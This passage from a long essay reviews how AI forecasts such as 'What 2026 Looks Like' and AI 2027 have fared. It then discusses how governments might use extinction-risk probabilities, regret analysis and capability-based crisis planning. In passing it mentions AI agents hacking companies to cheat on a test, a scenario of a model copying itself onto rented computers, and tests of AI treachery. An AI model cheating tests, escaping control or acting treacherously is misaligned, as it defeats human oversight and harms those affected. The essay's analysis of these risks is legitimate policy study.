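Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

He traces his own errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the comparable rise from 10% is to about 20%, not 12%. Both errors can make a sensible-looking forecast too low during rapid growth.

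Todd chose the comparisons in this review, which was not a forecasting tournament, and many of them depend on the same underlying acceleration. The results aren't entirely one-sided, though. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

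In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but says this makes the lack of disruption to jobs and daily life even more puzzling. Anyone who predicts a disaster has to be right about AI's effects on the world as well as its abilities, and forecasts so far have been much more accurate about its abilities.

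### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published his earlier scenario, an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like," in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a reader picked out the meaningful predictions for the first three years and graded each one:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
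|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post's totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong don't match its yearly counts. The share of predictions that were completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the last.

The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Some of the most impressive correct predictions were that AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year, and that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The incorrect predictions included that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage.

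The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The reader changed several scores after hearing from Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland, who did not check every prediction. Even the size of the error in the prediction about training runs depended on which model it was compared with. The reader first used a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and by that comparison the prediction was about 14 times too high. A commenter suggested Grok-2, trained with about 3 × 10²⁵, and by that comparison it was too high by less than a factor of two. Grok-2 is the fairer comparison because the prediction was about the largest run.

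Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had anticipated systems that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of AI agents that check one another's work, though he admitted to some luck in getting the years right. He had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, but there are already billions.

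Kokotajlo's largest miss was his essay's political prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He said he was probably wrong, but added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their data. Other parts of the essay are easier to check. For example, he and Collier agreed that he had expected new chip factories too soon.

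### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed grading of *AI 2027* is by two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo. In February 2026, they compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and calculated how fast each quantity was changing relative to the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep computing power from dominating the result, the forecasters grouped the predictions by category before averaging. Averaging all 15 individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the method they chose was less favorable to their own scenario.

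The individual results were uneven. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The story's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors estimate that the real lead among American companies is zero to two months. That difference matters because one company pulls far ahead in the plot. Some of the correct qualitative predictions were easy to make. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one passage, about training methods, was already true when they published it.

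The estimated pace has risen since. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. If that estimate is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the 2025 story, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR's result was closer to the story than to the recent forecasts by Lifland's team. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of acceleration that fast by November.

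Progress looks slower when measured by time horizons. In a typical run of the original timing model that matched the story's pace, AI could complete coding tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is less than a quarter of that, even though it requires only 50% success. Whether reality is ahead of the story or behind it depends on which measure one considers central.

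Outside critics prefer data from real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than research, and that the gap between the forecasts and practice is growing. He relies partly on internal figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is rapid improvement, but still far from 80% success, even on tasks this short. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam's data are evidence against AI working unsupervised for long stretches by 2027, but weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, because a person can check the work of many unreliable agents and keep what succeeds.

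### Why one story is hard to score

Kokotajlo's essay gave no probabilities for most of its claims, so a grader can count how many came true but cannot tell whether that is more or fewer than Kokotajlo should have expected.

The count depends on what the grader considers a prediction. The reader who graded the 2021 essay also had the AI model o3-mini find and score the predictions for 2022 and 2023. It found two that the reader had missed and combined some that the reader had listed separately, and its scores differed from the reader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model could not search the web, which probably made its scores worse. Two careful people could also draw up different lists.

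A correct forecast is informative only if rival views made the outcome less likely. Suppose a reader starts with equal confidence in *AI 2027* and a more cautious forecast. If *AI 2027* gave an outcome an 80% chance and the cautious forecast gave it 60%, seeing that outcome raises the reader's confidence in *AI 2027* only from 50% to 57%. If the cautious forecast had given it 10%, the reader's confidence would rise to 89%. A fair test would apply the same grading method to several scenarios written at the same time. Few such rivals exist, and readers are more likely to hear about a scenario from 2021 if it proved accurate.

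### From capabilities to extinction

When Collier asked how much the 2021 essay's success should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the newer story covers more changes in technology, including completely new kinds of AI and systems that speed up their own development. The essay's record also covers only years in which people stayed in control.

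Success at predicting capabilities bears on only part of an extinction forecast, since capable AI might exist without killing everyone. A superforecaster who put extinction by AI at 0.38% and capable AI at 25% would raise the extinction estimate to about 1.5% on learning for certain that such AI will exist. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already thought very capable AI was 90% likely by 2100, so certainty would raise their median for existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

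This calculation leaves out timing. If capable AI arrives decades earlier than expected, there is less time to learn how to control it and more of the century in which it could do harm, so the second probability may rise too. Forecasters who gave low numbers mainly because they expected AI to develop slowly have good reason to revise them. Those who doubted that AI would turn on people, or that it could kill everyone, have much less new evidence from the past few years.

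There is little agreement on how to weigh evidence such as the Riemann proof. In the 2023 study, the median participant on each side had expected such a result to make little difference to their estimate. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis the obvious advance warning of dangerously advanced AI. It also notes that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

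Predictions about how AI systems behave are more relevant than predictions about what they can do, but they are harder to grade. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that the results would be confusing and disputed. Collier thinks this happened a lot in 2025. It was a good prediction, but it covered only the state of the debate, not which side would turn out to be right.

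## Using scenarios and probabilities to make decisions

The available evidence can't settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but governments still have to decide whether to restrict it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should leave estimates of that likelihood out of the decision. They say a democratic state must justify limiting people's freedom, for instance by restricting AI models that anyone can download, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't a justification unless the forecaster can explain how they reached it. They don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions.

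Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in autumn 2026 because they thought the latest estimates were no more rigorous than the earlier ones. In a new preface, they say they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead, and that they support numerical forecasts of most other things. Narayanan advises LEAP.

### Three ways to justify a probability

In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by pointing to past cases, using a model, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

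Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. An insurer has to choose which earlier drivers to compare a customer with, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused would not help much either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on them would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems and not the future ones that people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct comparison class, so the difference between car insurance and AI is one of degree.

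Models can work even for events nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, which lets them estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either. Some researchers have used the amount of computing the human brain does to estimate how much AGI needs, but such a model leaves out whether people could control the AGI.

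A forecaster who has a model must still decide how to summarize it. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%. Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution should use the average, because it is the overall chance of disaster given the analyst's beliefs. The middle value fairly describes a typical case, but using it would understate what the precaution is worth.

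That leaves judgment, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation rather than the models they had hoped for. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

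A track record can't easily show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this forecaster gives the wrong probability for only about one event in a hundred, and is never off by more than a percentage point. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would be ahead, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

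These huge numbers depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a tournament asked only about 300 independent events, each with a true chance of about one in a million. Someone who gave each event a 1% chance would expect three to happen. Most likely none would, which would have only about a 5% chance if the 1% forecasts were right. So a tournament could show who exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not whether they exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI.

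Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They pay much less attention to reasons estimates might be too low. They defend this imbalance by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict others' freedom, but that is a political principle, not evidence about the risk. They advise governments to reject limits on AI development and instead choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

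### The probability inside a decision

In a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay first appeared, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, so policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which compares the probability of extinction with restrictions to the probability without them.

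In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defends stated probabilities because they let people see who forecasts AI progress accurately. She also thinks they complement scenario planning. Her accuracy argument holds for AI progress but not for extinction.

A more basic reply is that an official who refuses to name a probability still acts on one. Suppose extinction has probability *p* and would be a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution would halve that probability. The precaution is worth 0.5 × *p* × 1,000, or 500*p* units, so it is worth taking when *p* is greater than its cost divided by 500. The last two columns of the table use the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

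| Cost of the precaution | Pays if the risk is above | Net gain at 0.38% | Net gain at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.2% | 0.9 units | 14 units |
| 10 units | 2% | −8.1 units | 5 units |

Both groups should support the cheap precaution and disagree about the expensive one. Their different risk estimates lead to different decisions only for precautions that cost between 1.9 and 15 units. A government that accepts the other numbers but turns down the cheap precaution is acting as if the risk is below 0.2%. Using a threshold makes an official's task easier, because the official needs to know only whether the risk is above or below it, though this doesn't make any estimate reliable.

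In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania commented that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance warrant very similar policies. In this example, that holds for any precaution that costs less than 10 units, but not for one that costs 50.

The other inputs can matter as much as the probability. If the precaution cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the cheap version would be worth its cost only if the risk were above 1%, and the two groups would disagree about that version too. Precautions may also create new dangers. At 0.38%, halving the risk removes 0.19 percentage points, so a precaution that added 0.2 points of risk in some other way would do more harm than good. At 3%, the same precaution would still reduce the risk by 1.3 points overall.

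The size of the loss is harder to agree on. If extinction counted as a million units because it would also prevent all future lives, even the expensive precaution would be worth taking at any probability above 0.002%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is fair when someone treats extinction as an almost infinite loss and then lets any probability, however small, decide. It is weaker when the loss is finite and the probability is 3%, although Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the 3% has no more basis than a guess.

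An official also has to know what an estimate assumes. Another of Hanania's readers suggested that some low forecasts may already allow for governments banning or curbing AI. If a forecaster says 0.38% because they expect strict regulation, the estimate is no reason to skip the regulation. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the same point about asteroids: being sure that people would deflect one would not be a reason to leave it alone. The commenter thought this problem couldn't be solved for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway and nobody can say what the risk would be if they didn't. But an official doesn't need that figure to compare the risk under one policy with the risk under another, which is what conditional forecasts try to estimate.

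### An outsider tries to decide

Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked the mathematician Timothy Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he agreed although he was no expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted more people to think about the risk. Advising an institute is a small precaution, so he could reasonably accept before settling on a probability.

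Gowers sorts the arguments into layers, starting with the objections that occur to people immediately, then the usual replies, then the answers to those replies. His main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks his arguments hardly went beyond the first layer until recently. He had avoided reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, partly because he feared it would leave him with moral duties he did not want. When he read it, he finished within a day and thought it better than he had expected.

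He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and asks only that people who dismiss the risk find out how others have responded to their reasons. People can meet this modest standard without changing their minds, as the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did.

Gowers also supports Tsimerman's project by calculating that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives on average. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 3%, the figure is about 250,000. The first reading only requires the total risk to be at least 0.1%. But it also requires an estimate of how much difference mathematicians would make, which may be just as hard to justify as an estimate of the total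 risk.

### Choosing by regret

Planners who can't agree on probabilities can compare options by regret. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that scenario. They find each option's largest regret across the scenarios and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

To extend the example, suppose that the 10-unit precaution would cut the average loss from dangerous AI to 500 units, and that a complete halt to AI development would cost 200 units and prevent the loss. A third scenario covers a halt that backfires. In it, AI would have been safe, but the halt lets a careless rival take the lead and cause the full loss. Each cell gives the total cost, with the regret in parentheses:

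| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | A halt backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 1,000 (800) | 0 (0) |
| Take the precaution | 10 (10) | 510 (310) | 10 (10) |
| Halt development | 200 (200) | 200 (0) | 1,200 (1,200) |

If the planner considers only the first scenario, doing nothing is best. With the first two, the worst regrets are 800, 310 and 200, so the planner chooses the halt, which has the lowest. With all three, the halt's worst regret rises to 1,200, so the planner chooses the precaution instead. The choice depends on which scenarios are included, even though none has been given a probability.

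The rule can also favor options that few forecasters would support. If only the first two scenarios are possible, the halt has the lowest expected loss only when the chance of dangerous AI is above 38%. At 3%, the precaution has the lowest expected loss, and at 0.38%, doing nothing does. A planner who chooses the halt for its low regret is therefore acting as if the chance were above 38%.

The planner also uses probability when deciding which scenarios to include. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. A planner who leaves aliens off the list presumably does so because an invasion seems so unlikely. Regret is still useful in a dispute, because people who can't agree on a probability may be able to agree on a list of scenarios, and the table shows them which scenario determines the choice.

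### Planning with triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimize a plan around a single estimate. Planners should focus on plausible, serious futures for which preparation is inadequate, then look for actions that would help in most of them. Their examples of such actions for governments include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems and setting up forums where countries can coordinate. Strict near-term safety rules, by contrast, make sense mainly if AGI is close.

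Some people reject the argument that preparing too much always does less harm than preparing too little. Early rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can measure how much research the rules prevent. Taken to extremes, the argument would also justify almost any spending.

Different policies should also depend on different evidence. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so testers need access before its release. Support for displaced workers can start once there are signs of job losses, but legislators have to set up the programs years earlier.

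RAND's suggested triggers for reconsidering a plan include AI completing software projects that last several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first may not be far off, since METR's 27-hour time horizon (at 50% success) is less than two doublings from two working weeks.

Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to start a review rather than an automatic response. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and reached other remarkable milestones without any one of them changing policy dramatically, and that people often dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. But officials who are free to choose their response could hold a review and then do nothing. Many of the recommended preparations would also not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years, as some leaders of AI companies expect.

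### Planning by capability

A country that uses a risk register to rank threats by likelihood and impact can still prepare for the wrong version of a disaster. Influenza topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that planning start from what a government must be able to do. For instance, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, someone would have to detect it, and some agency would need the legal power to have it shut down.

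Their method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, the researchers chose three two-way distinctions, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, and collected scenarios across the eight combinations. They then listed 65 capabilities that each pair an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is relevant, whether a government could use it without preparation and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

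A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings of capabilities. For example, it could favor capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or it could consider only the worst scenarios. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, at most twice each. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result held up, a government could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

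The pilot also suggests why these steps may not be enough. The researchers counted mobilizing institutions as a capability that could change the course of the crisis in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed AI. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, and a government that lacked any one of them might fail completely. Naming a lead agency for each type of crisis is cheap and sensible, but it would do little by itself in the scenarios closest to extinction.

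Mengesha and colleagues give their scenarios no weights, and they admit that the choice of scenarios in the library then acts as the weighting. The United States had this problem in the mid-2000s, when 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism and skewed the resulting list of capabilities toward it. The new library is instead biased toward crises with a clear beginning, which the researchers preferred. A gradual loss of human influence over decades might never trigger the response they are planning.

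### Stories that change policy

Some critics worry mainly about how catastrophe scenarios already affect politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such narratives are shifting power and policy. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, about the "risk of extinction from AI." The same group helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. Critics say such proposals draw attention away from present problems, including the power of those companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

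These examples show that the warnings reached politicians, but are weaker evidence of who benefited. SB 1047 would have placed new duties on the largest companies, and California's governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues cite Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investor Marc Andreessen, whom they call an accelerationist (someone who wants technology to advance faster). A person with that view is unlikely to have passed fear of AI on to Vance.

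Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over doom forecasts increases risk, because frightened people may hand power to undeserving people who promise them safety.

Harford adds that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Tetlock's AI forecasters give this complaint some support. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 8.5% from any cause and less than 5% from AI, which implies that at least two-fifths of the risk comes from other causes.

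The events of September 2026 show how quickly politicians can respond to a warning. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk within about a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of 20 years. Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Surveys with similar probabilities had been public for years, so the reaction can't have been due to the numbers alone. Noahpinion suggests that people may have been responding to AI solving a famous mathematical problem, or to AI agents hacking several companies to cheat on a test.

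The usual reply to the charge of hype is that people with no stake in the AI companies are worried too. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reports that 42 mathematicians wrote to the society's president to say they were worried. Terence Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. The signatories' firsthand experience is good evidence of how quickly AI is improving at mathematics, but not of whether it would kill anyone. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* finds no framework behind the probabilities, but warns critics on the left against dismissing the danger as one more self-serving story from the industry.

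Reassuring stories also have political effects, since a company that wants fewer rules benefits when people believe AI is harmless. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict, because expectations of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed it up, while expectations of slow progress can make people complacent. A forecast's political effects are therefore a reason to examine the policies based on it, but they can't show whether the forecast is right.

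Planners can include the abuse of power among the dangers they prepare for, as Mengesha and colleagues do by making concentration of power one of their four classes of crisis. A law that let an agency shut down any data center would then have to be acceptable both in scenarios where the AI is the threat and in scenarios where the agency is.
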